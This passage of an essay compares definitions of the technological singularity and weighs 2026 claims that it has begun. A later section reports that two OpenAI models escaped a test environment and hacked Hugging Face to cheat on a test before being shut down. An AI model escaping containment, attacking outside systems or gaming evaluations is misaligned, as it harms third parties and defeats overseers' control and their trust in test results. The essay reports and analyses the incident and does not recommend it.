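If step 4 is true, it rules out every list of future powers, just as a completely unknowable Transcension would. Nobody could then know whether superhuman minds will make universes, so the strong version undermines both the view that godlike technology is coming and the view that it is a fantasy.

Vinge's writings are inconsistent about how much of the future can be foreseen. *The Coming Technological Singularity* says that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", yet it also predicts that achievements once expected in a million years will probably come within a century. Vinge could not predict this if the wall were opaque. His milder claim of 1998 removes the contradiction, since progress can be less understandable than before without being completely hidden.

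The milder claim is also much less specific. In the discussion collected by Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that it leaves the form of the post-human world entirely unspecified. Hanson, who had hoped to test a definite theory, gave up and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come once there are superhumans. On this reading, a singularity is equally compatible with a world full of Matrioshka brains and one in which nobody ever leaves the Earth.

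### Bostrom's reply

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom instead tried to describe what lay beyond the horizon. He expected any superintelligence to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so he rejected Vinge's suggestion that we see no sign of other civilisations because they have become too strange for us to interact with. He also thought that if several superintelligences competed, economics would help predict some of their behaviour.

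Bostrom's more ambitious idea was that we might be able to predict the distant future just by knowing what the makers of the first superintelligence value. He reasoned that people will create it, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. It would have the power to make the world fit those values, and no reason to change the most basic ones.

He called this the track hypothesis. Each set of values the makers might plausibly have defines a goal, the arrangement of matter that best satisfies those values. Once the world is on the track towards one of these goals, it will keep going until it gets there. If only a few sets of values are plausible, there are only a few possible futures.

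Bostrom admitted that we might not learn much from this. Even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximize pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter would produce the most, or imagine what the pleasure would feel like. He also allowed that the makers might give it the wrong values by mistake. He mentioned a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. By 2003 he was treating a similar machine, the one that makes paperclips, as a serious warning. If such mistakes are likely, we can't rely on the makers' values to predict what their creation will do.

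This problem affects his prediction about space less. A machine that wants to make park benches and one that wants to make people happy can both use more matter and energy, so they have the same reason to spread. We could therefore predict that a superintelligence would probably colonise other star systems without knowing what it would build there. Some goals, though, would give it no reason to expand. A superintelligence that wanted only to look after the Earth might stay here, and one that valued untouched wilderness might leave other star systems as they are. Smart also expects civilisations to turn inward rather than spread.

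### Limits and choices

The distinction between what transcended beings could do and what they would choose to do also helps settle the dispute between the horizon and the lists of powers. Vinge was writing about ability when he suggested that any goal a human can state might become attainable. He then raised the question of choice by asking, "So, what do you do after that, Human?"

Some limits are enough by themselves to support firm predictions. Suppose a superhuman mind appears on Earth in 2045. Unless something can travel faster than light, nothing the mind does can affect a star 500 light-years away before 2545. Astronomers can predict the star's behaviour until then as well as they can now, whatever the mind wants and however clever it is. The strong version of the horizon is therefore false for almost the whole universe, and would stay false for a very long time.

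Near the Earth, both sides can keep most of their claims if they separate what a technologically mature civilisation could do from what it would do. We have good reason to think that it could surround the Sun with solar collectors, because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses only known physics, but much less reason to think that it would. A writer can say that rebuilding stars will become possible and still accept that nobody knows what superhuman minds will want. Saying that they will rebuild stars requires a further argument about motives, such as Bostrom's point about space. Those who believe in a horizon have to stop saying "absolutely unpredictable", which Vinge had largely done by 1998.

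The distinction helps least with making universes, because in that case we don't know the limits either. Nobody can say whether a mature civilisation could make a baby universe, let alone whether it would want to. The limits are unknown because we lack an established theory of quantum gravity, not because of how clever the civilisation would be, and human physicists might find such a theory before any superhuman mind exists.

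## What the definitions have in common

Many of the same features appear in the accounts of the singularity described so far, but a feature that one account requires may be only a likely result in another. The table marks five features as defining, expected or absent in each account:

| Account | Superintelligence | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Unpredictability | Godlike technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
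| Transcension | Expected | Expected | Defining | Defining | Expected |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Expected | Defining | Defining | Expected | Expected |
| Tipler | Expected | Defining | Defining | Absent | Defining |
| Superintelligence definition | Defining | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Inflexion point | Absent | Defining | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Prediction horizon | Expected | Expected | Expected | Defining | Absent |

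"Acceleration" means that progress of some kind keeps getting faster. "Discontinuity" means a break after which human life can't continue as before, and "unpredictability" means that people living before the event can't foresee what comes after it.

Some of these entries are debatable. Kurzweil's 2024 definition requires people to connect their brains to far more powerful computers, which would make superintelligence part of the definition. For Tipler, information processing accelerates, and the discontinuity is the end of time. Supporters of the prediction horizon usually see superintelligence as the reason prediction fails, so superintelligence would come before the horizon or with it. The Extropians based their guess about timing on computers matching human brains, which falls short of superintelligence.

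No feature is part of the definition in more than three of the six accounts. Including features that the accounts expect but don't define the Singularity by, acceleration appears in all six, superintelligence and discontinuity in five each, and unpredictability and godlike technology in four each. Only Tipler makes godlike technology part of the definition.

### Eden's formula

The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines the three features that are most common in the table:

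singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence

Eden organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010. Writers disagreed about whether it would be an event or a period, whether it would be unique, and whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans, so it was unclear whether the idea was coherent. Eden then helped edit *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a collection of essays with replies from critics, and proposed the formula after several more years of work.

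He uses all three words broadly. What accelerates can be intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the pace of milestones in evolution. The discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which could last a few hours or several decades. A superintelligence is so much more intelligent than humans that IQ scores would be meaningless for it, and could be a machine or an enhanced human.

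The formula describes what people expect well. Five of the six accounts in the table include all three features, counting those that are expected but not part of the definition. But it works badly as a definition, because no account defines the singularity by all three. If a superhuman mind appeared in 2040 but technology kept improving at its old pace, that would be a singularity by Vinge's definition, but not if every part of the formula is necessary.

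Some writers define the singularity by a combination of features. Transpolitica requires an unprecedented break in history, AI that is more intelligent than humans in every respect, a change lasting at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. It does not require godlike technology. Its definition is stricter than Eden's formula in most ways, and would exclude a singularity in which enhanced humans became superintelligent before any machine did, or in which AI took thirty years to transform the world.

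Oliver Krüger's *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021) lists nine points that he thinks Vinge and Kurzweil share. They include rapid and radical change, superintelligent computers, human immortality and the impossibility of predicting what comes afterwards. Power over stars or spacetime is not among them. Vinge and Kurzweil agreed less than the list suggests. One of the points is that the singularity will happen in any case, but Vinge wrote only that it will happen if it *can*. By 1998 he had also largely given up the claim that what comes afterwards is impossible to predict.

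Godlike technology is missing from Eden's formula partly because of which accounts Eden chose to consider. Eden's time limit excludes Tipler, because the collapse of the universe he describes would not start for 10¹⁸ years. Tipler would otherwise fit the formula as well as Kurzweil does, since the two have the same entries in all three columns. The limit also excludes any definition that requires people to rebuild galaxies, because nothing can cross even our own galaxy by mid-century.

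Tipler also expects an earlier singularity. In a 2013 interview that Krüger quotes, he said the singularity in computer science would occur this century and that the final state of the universe requires it. On this view, the event Eden's formula describes is a small step towards the Omega Point.

The inflexion point is a harder case for Eden. The Extropians' most common guess for the near edge of their singularity was about 2035, so their account may fall within his time limit, but it lacks both superintelligence and discontinuity. Eden could say that it isn't a careful account, but he would need a reason other than the features it lacks, such as Yudkowsky's complaint that it has no argument behind it. Otherwise, the formula would be true only because he had excluded the exceptions.

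Superintelligence doesn't logically require acceleration either. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which human intelligence stays the same while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Suppose that nearly all people score between 90 and 110 on some scale, and that machines start at 0 and gain one point a year. The machines score below almost everyone for 90 years, then pass almost everyone in the next 20 and keep improving. People would probably experience this steady progress as a sudden leap, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

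The formula also covers two very different futures. Eden says "singularity" can refer to superintelligent machines, which many writers consider one of the greatest threats to human existence, or to enhanced humans who have overcome disease and ageing. He blames much of the confusion in public debate on mixing up the two. Both futures involve acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, so these three features don't determine whether a singularity would be good or bad for people.

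### Chaisson's many singularities

Eden's example of a dissenter is the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who wrote a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*. Eden says that Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, though the chapter differs slightly from this description.

Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. For example, a laptop that weighs 2.2 kilograms and uses 60 watts has a value of about 27 watts per kilogram. Some of Chaisson's figures, converted to these units, are:

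| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Most efficient plants | About 1 |
| Mammals and birds | Up to about 10 |
| Early farming societies | About 10 |
| Modern industrial societies | About 300 |
| Jet aircraft | About 3,000 |

Across nearly 14 billion years, the highest values have risen faster and faster. Chaisson concludes that the acceleration is real and a technological singularity, "viewed as an evolutionary milestone, is indeed near". But he thinks there have been many such milestones, including the first stars and galaxies, the origin of life, multicellular animals, and language, and he sees no reason to consider the next one more important.

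Chaisson accepts discontinuity if the word means only a turning point, but he denies that the coming one is unique. He would therefore reject Transpolitica's definition, which calls for an unprecedented break. He can accept Eden's formula on this point because Eden uses "discontinuity" broadly.

It is less clear that he accepts superintelligence. He writes that his figures measure complexity and "not necessarily" intelligence, and that computers aren't more intelligent than humans just because they process data quickly. He does expect something more complex than humanity to appear. He also thinks humans and machines might coexist, as stars and galaxies do.

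Chaisson's measure gives odd results. In a reply printed after the chapter, Modis calls it the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but points out that it makes a jet engine a thousand times more complex than a mammal, and riding a bicycle ten times more complex than playing the violin. The measure also misses most of the progress in computing, the kind of progress on which Kurzweil's case for the singularity rests. Chaisson gives about 32 watts per kilogram for the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer, and 28 for a MacBook, so by his measure computers became slightly less complex despite decades of better chips.

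Even if the measure were perfect, Chaisson's point about importance would depend on whose history is meant. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was one of many that have hit the Earth, and it might be a minor event in the history of the solar system. Von Neumann's remark was about the history of the human race, and an event could be ordinary on Chaisson's scale and still end human affairs as we know them. Chaisson himself says that the singularity may be central, and even threatening, to beings on Earth.

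### Theosis and apocalypse

Other critics think the accounts share the form of a religious belief. In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), Michael Zimmerman connects the singularity with *theosis*, the Christian idea that humans can become godlike.

Zimmerman begins with St Paul, who wrote that believers are transfigured into the likeness of Christ. Martin Luther wrote in 1515 that God became man so that man should become God. Three centuries later, the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who had trained as a Lutheran theologian, changed the idea substantially by arguing that God becomes fully conscious only through human history, as people come to understand nature and themselves. In Zimmerman's view, Kurzweil continues this line of thought but gives the last stage to our posthuman descendants, who he predicts will fill the universe with intelligence until it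 wakes up. Kurzweil called the result "about as close to God as I can imagine".

Zimmerman recognises that the differences are large. For Paul and Luther, theosis is a gift from God that nobody can achieve by their own efforts. Posthumans would make themselves godlike with technology, which Zimmerman considers impossible to reconcile with orthodox Christianity. Paul also expected God to redeem the human body, while Kurzweil expects people to leave it behind.

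Zimmerman thinks posthumanists draw on this tradition whether or not they realise it, though he notes that many of them deny their predictions have any religious content. The parallels he finds don't prove that influence, because people in many cultures have wanted to be wiser and stronger and to avoid death, and two writers could arrive at similar hopes independently. The evidence for influence is much stronger when an author names his sources, as Tipler does with Teilhard.

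The scholar of religion Robert Geraci compares the singularity with prophecies about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson summarise his argument that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their claims from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. These writings describe a world divided between good and evil, which God will replace with a better one. Geraci calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson also mention Noreen Herzfeld, who had earlier accepted that digital technology might offer some of what religions promise, but found its advocates at odds with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

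Krüger finds similarities and differences. In Revelation, signs show that the end is near, and Kurzweil similarly lists milestones before the singularity. But Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, while Vinge and Kurzweil say that it is hard or impossible to see past the singularity. In Christian and Jewish tradition, salvation depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived, but the posthumanists Krüger studied offer immortality to everyone alive at the time, whatever they have done.

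Kurzweil wrote that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. Krüger reports that this reminded the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who also contributed to *Singularity Hypotheses*, of Anselm of Canterbury. Anselm wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul.

These comparisons draw on different parts of religion and suit different accounts. Theosis resembles Transcension, in which people become something far greater than human. Anselm's light resembles the prediction horizon. Tipler deliberately included a God and a resurrection in his theory. The inflexion point doesn't resemble any of these religious ideas, since a logistic curve involves no salvation or judgement. The superintelligence definition doesn't require salvation either, because a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips would satisfy it. The religious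 reading therefore helps to explain some accounts, especially Kurzweil's and Tipler's, but it doesn't identify a core that all six share.

### Does the resemblance matter?

In his 2007 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky complained about a meaning of "singularity" that he called "Apocalyptism". He was describing people who read a blog post about a newspaper article, learn none of the theses, conclude that some nerds expect something huge and unspecified to happen, and dismiss it as "geek religion". He objected that they have replaced the claims with a description of the people who make them.

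Yudkowsky himself invited the comparison with religion in his early writing. According to Krüger, Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 1999 called for a sharp distinction between the singularity and religious ideas, yet it also discussed humans becoming gods and held that anyone who favours this must want it for everybody. At about that time, he also wrote that he was working "to save everyone". These statements reflect his hopes, which have no bearing on whether a machine can improve its own design.

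A true idea can resemble a religious one. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the proposal partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis, though that resemblance was not evidence for or against it. Astronomers later found good evidence that the universe did begin in a hot, dense state.

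Resemblance can still be a reason to check for wishful thinking. Krüger describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, an MIT professor, who had noticed that almost all the forecasters she looked at expected immortality to arrive within their own lifetimes, when they would be around 70. He also cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 257 predictions about when AI would arrive. Most predicted dates were 15 to 20 years ahead, and experts' predictions varied as much as everyone else's.

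The two patterns suggest different motives. If forecasters chose dates that would save their own lives, a 30-year-old could predict the Singularity in 40 years, but a 60-year-old would have to predict it in 10. A date that is always 15 to 20 years away fits better with Bostrom's explanation that two decades is near enough to attract attention and far enough away for the necessary breakthroughs to seem possible. Both patterns are good reasons to distrust a forecaster's date, but they don't show that the event will never happen.

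Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make a more serious charge in another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. They call belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of argument or evidence. This criticism is about people's reasons for the belief, so it could be right even if the singularity looked nothing like a religion.

The criticism seems fair when applied to some believers. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that a singularity happens to every intelligent species that doesn't destroy itself first, which nobody could have known. The criticism doesn't fit Davidson and colleagues, who state their assumptions and give explicit probabilities, so someone who thinks a figure is too high can say which assumption is wrong.

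Recent criticism of the singularity can avoid mentioning religion. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) considers the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. If he is right, the objection applies regardless of the defenders' religious beliefs.

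Some believers welcome the religious reading. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *The Urgency of Superintelligent Communion* (2026) describes God as a physically embodied superhumanity that people are invited to join collectively. It argues that humans should respond to the danger of machine intelligence by integrating with it, and that religion can provide the shared purpose this would require. Critics who compare the singularity with theosis often do so to discredit it, but this group sees the resemblance as a reason to embrace it.

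### Nine meanings

Perhaps the accounts have no common core, and "singularity" is simply a word with several overlapping meanings. Sandberg lists nine:

| Meaning | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology |
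| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a mind smarter than any human |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation |
| Complexity disaster | Growing connections bring larger rewards but also instability, which ends in a crisis |
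| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some area becomes infinite in a finite time |

Several of these definitions overlap. An intelligence explosion is a kind of self-improving technology, and it would produce superintelligence if it went on long enough. Others have little to do with one another. A complexity disaster might happen to a financial system without anyone creating a new kind of mind. A phase transition could happen when small systems join to form a larger one with its own means of control, the way single cells once joined to form animals. Humanity might become a kind of superorganism in the same way, without any individual mind becoming cleverer.

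Two of the nine meanings, an inflexion point and infinite progress, exclude each other within any one area. At an inflexion point, progress reaches its highest speed and then slows, so that speed is finite, while infinite progress has no highest speed. No single event in that area could therefore be a singularity in all nine senses.

Sandberg also lists ways writers differ even when they agree on a meaning. The change might begin with one small group or involve the whole world economy. It might happen at the speed of computers, of human decisions or of historical change. Writers also disagree about whether the moment itself, its uniqueness or the long trend behind it is most important. Chaisson, for example, accepts the trend but not the uniqueness.

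Singularity University has offered courses on new technology since 2008. According to Transpolitica, it uses "singularity" more broadly, to mean the disruption that follows when a technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography overtook film. By this definition, there have been dozens of singularities.

A word can be useful without having a single definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game": chess, football and throwing a ball against a wall share no single feature that makes them all games. But people argue about when the singularity will happen, and two people who use the word differently can't settle that by looking at the same evidence.

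Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term but thinks that most uses belong to three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He also finds a theme in the early remarks of Ulam and Good, in which faster technological change leads rapidly to a state that challenges the present human condition. This theme is close to Eden's acceleration and discontinuity, though it doesn't cover all nine meanings.

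### Three schools

Yudkowsky had divided the subject in almost the same way in 2007. He attributed a modest "core" claim and a "strong" claim to each of three schools:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict roughly when new technologies will arrive |
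| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after that point |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level |

He argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. If advances in technology speed up further advances, people will probably learn to improve minds sooner. Improved minds can then make further improvements, and a world with such minds would be very strange to us.

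The schools conflict once they make their strong claims. Someone might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. If the strong event horizon claim is right, this person can't know what will happen in 2099. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is right, progress will be far ahead of the trend by then, because minds running on fast hardware will be doing the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, because forecasting a surge to superintelligence means predicting what happens after the first superhuman mind.

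Kurzweil comes close to holding two of the strong claims at once. He makes forecasts for the end of the century, but he also compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. He avoids a direct contradiction by saying only that seeing beyond the singularity is "difficult".

Yudkowsky's three core claims support one another without having anything in common. The claim about accelerating change doesn't refer to superhuman minds, and the claim about improving minds would be true even if other technologies stood still. None of the three refers to godlike technology.

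Together, the definitions describe a sequence of events. Technology speeds up, and eventually someone uses it to create or become a superhuman mind. Progress then becomes faster still, and people today can't foresee much of what follows. In time, the new minds gain enormous power over matter, and progress slows as it approaches the limits of physics. Most of the definitions call a different part of this sequence the singularity. Kurzweil chooses the period when rapid change transforms human life, Vinge the creation of the superhuman mind, and the Extropians the moment when progress is fastest. This is why many writers expect the same events but disagree about what the word means.

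The definitions therefore have no common core, but the accounts share more than a name. The sequence could still fail at any step, and some accounts fit it poorly. In a linear takeover, superhuman minds appear without any acceleration. A complexity disaster might stop progress before anyone creates superhuman minds. Tipler's Omega Point comes so late that the earlier steps could have happened at almost any speed.

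According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, the term "singularity" has been used inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. They talk instead about an "intelligence explosion" or a "takeoff", meaning the transition to superintelligence, and they treat its speed and its smoothness as separate questions. Paul Christiano, for example, predicts a takeoff that is gradual at first and has no sudden jump, but eventually becomes extremely fast. It would be hard to say whether that counts as a singularity.

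## Cases on which the definitions disagree

The definitions disagree most clearly when superintelligence, very fast change or great power over matter arrives without the others. Four imaginary cases show how, and the events of 2026 provide a real one.

### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

Suppose that assemblers, machines able to build almost anything from molecules up, spread across the world within ten years, but nobody creates a superhuman mind. Bostrom said in 1998 that this would not be a singularity, and it would not be one by Vinge's definition either. But if the singularity is defined as the arrival of the first grade of godlike technology, it happens on the day the first assembler works, before it has made anything useful.

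Kurzweil's 2005 definition depends on how fast human life changes. The Industrial Revolution took roughly a century, so ten years in which most goods and medicines changed might well count. Bostrom seems to have judged by speed too, but he thought several years was too slow. Neither said how fast the change must be. By Kurzweil's 2024 definition, there would be no singularity until people used the machines to connect their brains to computers.

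People have written about assemblers since the 1980s, so they might foresee much of what happened. The prediction horizon therefore probably wouldn't arrive.

### Superintelligence without nanotechnology

Suppose that someone creates a superhuman mind, but chemistry turns out not to allow assemblers. This is a singularity by Vinge's definition. Bostrom said only that it might be one, and thought it more likely to count if the important features of the world include thoughts and experiences. These could change greatly with little visible physical change, because a data centre that housed most of the thinking on Earth would look much like any other from the outside.

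This case can't satisfy Kurzweil's 2024 definition, which requires nanotechnology in the brain. It could still lead to the second grade of godlike technology, because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would also work with 500-tonne replicators, which don't have to be built atom by atom. A civilisation might therefore surround its star with solar collectors without reaching the first grade.

Bostrom doubted that either of these situations would last. Nanotechnology would provide computers more powerful than a brain, on which people could develop AI or run high-speed copies of outstanding human brains. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. If he was right, the two definitions would give dates only a few years apart. He allowed for a longer gap if the software proved very hard to write.

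### A galaxy enclosed in 100,000 years

A civilisation that started from Earth and enclosed every star in the Milky Way within 100,000 years would be working almost as fast as physics permits. The far edge of the galaxy is about 75,000 light-years away, so the builders would have to travel at more than three quarters of the speed of light. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so the builders would have to enclose an average of at least a million a year, or about one every 30 seconds.

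Expanding from one star to 100 billion would not feel fast to anyone living through it. It takes about 37 doublings, or one every 2,700 years. That is growth of about 0.03% a year, roughly a hundredth of the world economy's current rate. The builders could use the same design throughout, and astronomers could predict which stars would disappear from view over the next thousand years, and when.

This is not a singularity by Kurzweil's definitions, though it would achieve much of what he predicts for his sixth epoch. It also involves no prediction horizon. Whether it follows a singularity in Vinge's sense depends on who the builders are, since patient humans with self-copying machines could do the work.

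If the singularity is defined by the second grade of godlike technology, there is certainly one, but it is hard to say when. It comes near the beginning if enclosing one star is enough, but if the whole galaxy is necessary, the turning point lasts about a third as long as our species has existed.

### Physicists who make a universe

Finally, suppose that human physicists, without help from a superhuman mind, create a baby universe that they can never enter or observe. This is a singularity if making a universe is the defining feature, but it is a Vastening only if one of Broderick's three powers is enough.

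This case is not a singularity by any of the other definitions. Nobody becomes more intelligent, the economy carries on as before, and next year is no harder to predict. However, it is the only one of the four cases likely to involve a singularity in the physicist's sense, at the centre of the black hole that the experiment leaves behind.

The table gives the answers when each case contains only what its description mentions:

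| Defining feature | Nanotechnology alone | Superintelligence alone | Enclosed galaxy | Baby universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building things atom by atom | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reorganising matter on an astronomical scale | No | No | Yes | No |
| Making a universe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Transcension | No | Only if humans become it or give way to it | No | No |
| Rapid, irreversible change in human life (Kurzweil, 2005) | Probably | Probably | No | No |
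| Brains connected to computers (Kurzweil, 2024) | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inflexion point | Only if progress then slows | Only if progress then slows | No | No |
| Prediction horizon | Probably not | Probably | No | No |

The table omits Tipler's Omega Point because none of the cases involves the end of the universe. Each of the three grades of godlike technology fits a different case, so a writer who defines the singularity by "godlike technology" has to say which grade they mean.

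### The claims of 2026

In his June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself.

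Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, went further in January 2026. According to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, he posted on X that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity".

On 19 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended the main presentation at Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview a few hours later, reported in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he had chosen the line deliberately.

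In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat on the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other recent advances (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). He also said that AI had followed an exponential curve, with no single moment that stood out as the tipping point.

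### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that, as far as he knew, none of these people had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through several possible definitions and argued that the claim was false on all of them. People could still switch AI off, their brains had not merged with it, and they could still see some way into the future. He called the idea that AI had surpassed humans at everything "laughable".

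The news coverage supports his complaint about definitions. ABC News explained Altman's singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez as the point at which it surpasses humans. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, it is the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI improving itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes a point after which nobody can predict the technology's progress. Altman could be right under one of these definitions and wrong under the other three.

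Hassabis is a partial exception to Marcus's complaint. He told Semafor that in his interpretation, the singularity "means the era that we're in". Taken literally, this makes the claim true whatever AI can do, and it doesn't fit the image of foothills, which people cross before they reach the mountains. He was more specific in a conversation at the same conference. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away and that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow. He expected gradual but very fast improvement, and no particular day when the world would wake up to superintelligence.

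His test for AGI is precise enough to use. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could come up with Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. Passing would show great scientific originality but would not require any power over matter.

### A crossing that nobody notices

Bostrom suggested another reason people might disagree, telling Business Insider (as quoted in The Week) that we may never know exactly when we cross into the singularity. He compared this to falling into a black hole, where a person passes the event horizon and can never return, while "everything still seems the same as before".

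Vinge used the horizon to mean that people can't see into the singularity, while Bostrom uses it to mean that they can't turn back. If the singularity is a point of no return, life could seem normal for years afterwards, so its seeming normal now wouldn't count for or against Altman. A physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon is from its mass, but nobody has a formula for the point at which people lose the ability to stop AI.

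Some evidence suggests that people can still stop. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI was able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face and later paused some of its training because of the incident. It is less clear whether every company in every country would stop. Marcus thinks that people could stop and that greed is the main reason they don't.

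The neuroscientist Anil Seth also told Live Science that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, but his reason was mathematical, and much the same as the problem with Kurzweil's "knee of the curve". From any point on an exponential curve, the path looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so people in any year would have felt that they were at the decisive moment.

Seth's argument is a problem for anyone who relies on that feeling, but less so for Vinge's definition, because someone could test a machine against the best human experts without looking at a curve. Vinge warned in 1993 that the event that triggered the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. The attack on Hugging Face was unexpected, but most security failures are. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the attack on a badly built test environment.

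Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, proposed a stricter standard. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had escaped, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them. Few of the definitions require this kind of independence. The closest is Smart's, which includes technology that develops fully autonomously.

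### Is AI superintelligent yet?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, which he wrote "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran it through several independent checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false result.

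According to Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?*, an OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so AI with some human guidance has gone beyond what people had managed alone in at least this part of mathematics. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires more than that, because it covers "practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Seth said that current systems are very good at coding and proofs but weaker at common sense and at acting in the physical world. Bostrom pointed out that they don't keep learning from experience, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

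Marcus used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. He thought that AI could do at most two of them, but he was writing months before the Riemann proof, which would surely deserve a Nobel Prize if there were one for mathematics. His count may therefore be out of date, although even a much higher count would not cover every field.

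By Vinge's definition, the singularity has not happened. Even people who expect it very soon speak of it as a future event. For example, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), published on 27 November.

### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

An intelligence explosion is a process, so it could begin before anyone has a superintelligence. The best public evidence about it comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that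 Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. About 30,000 AI agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time.

The rise is striking, but it can't continue at that pace. Going from 1% to 26% in six months means doubling about every five or six weeks, and at that rate the share would have passed 100% in November. It also doesn't tell us directly how much faster research has become. Suppose that Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed. The whole job would then take 74% of the original time, so research would go

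1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

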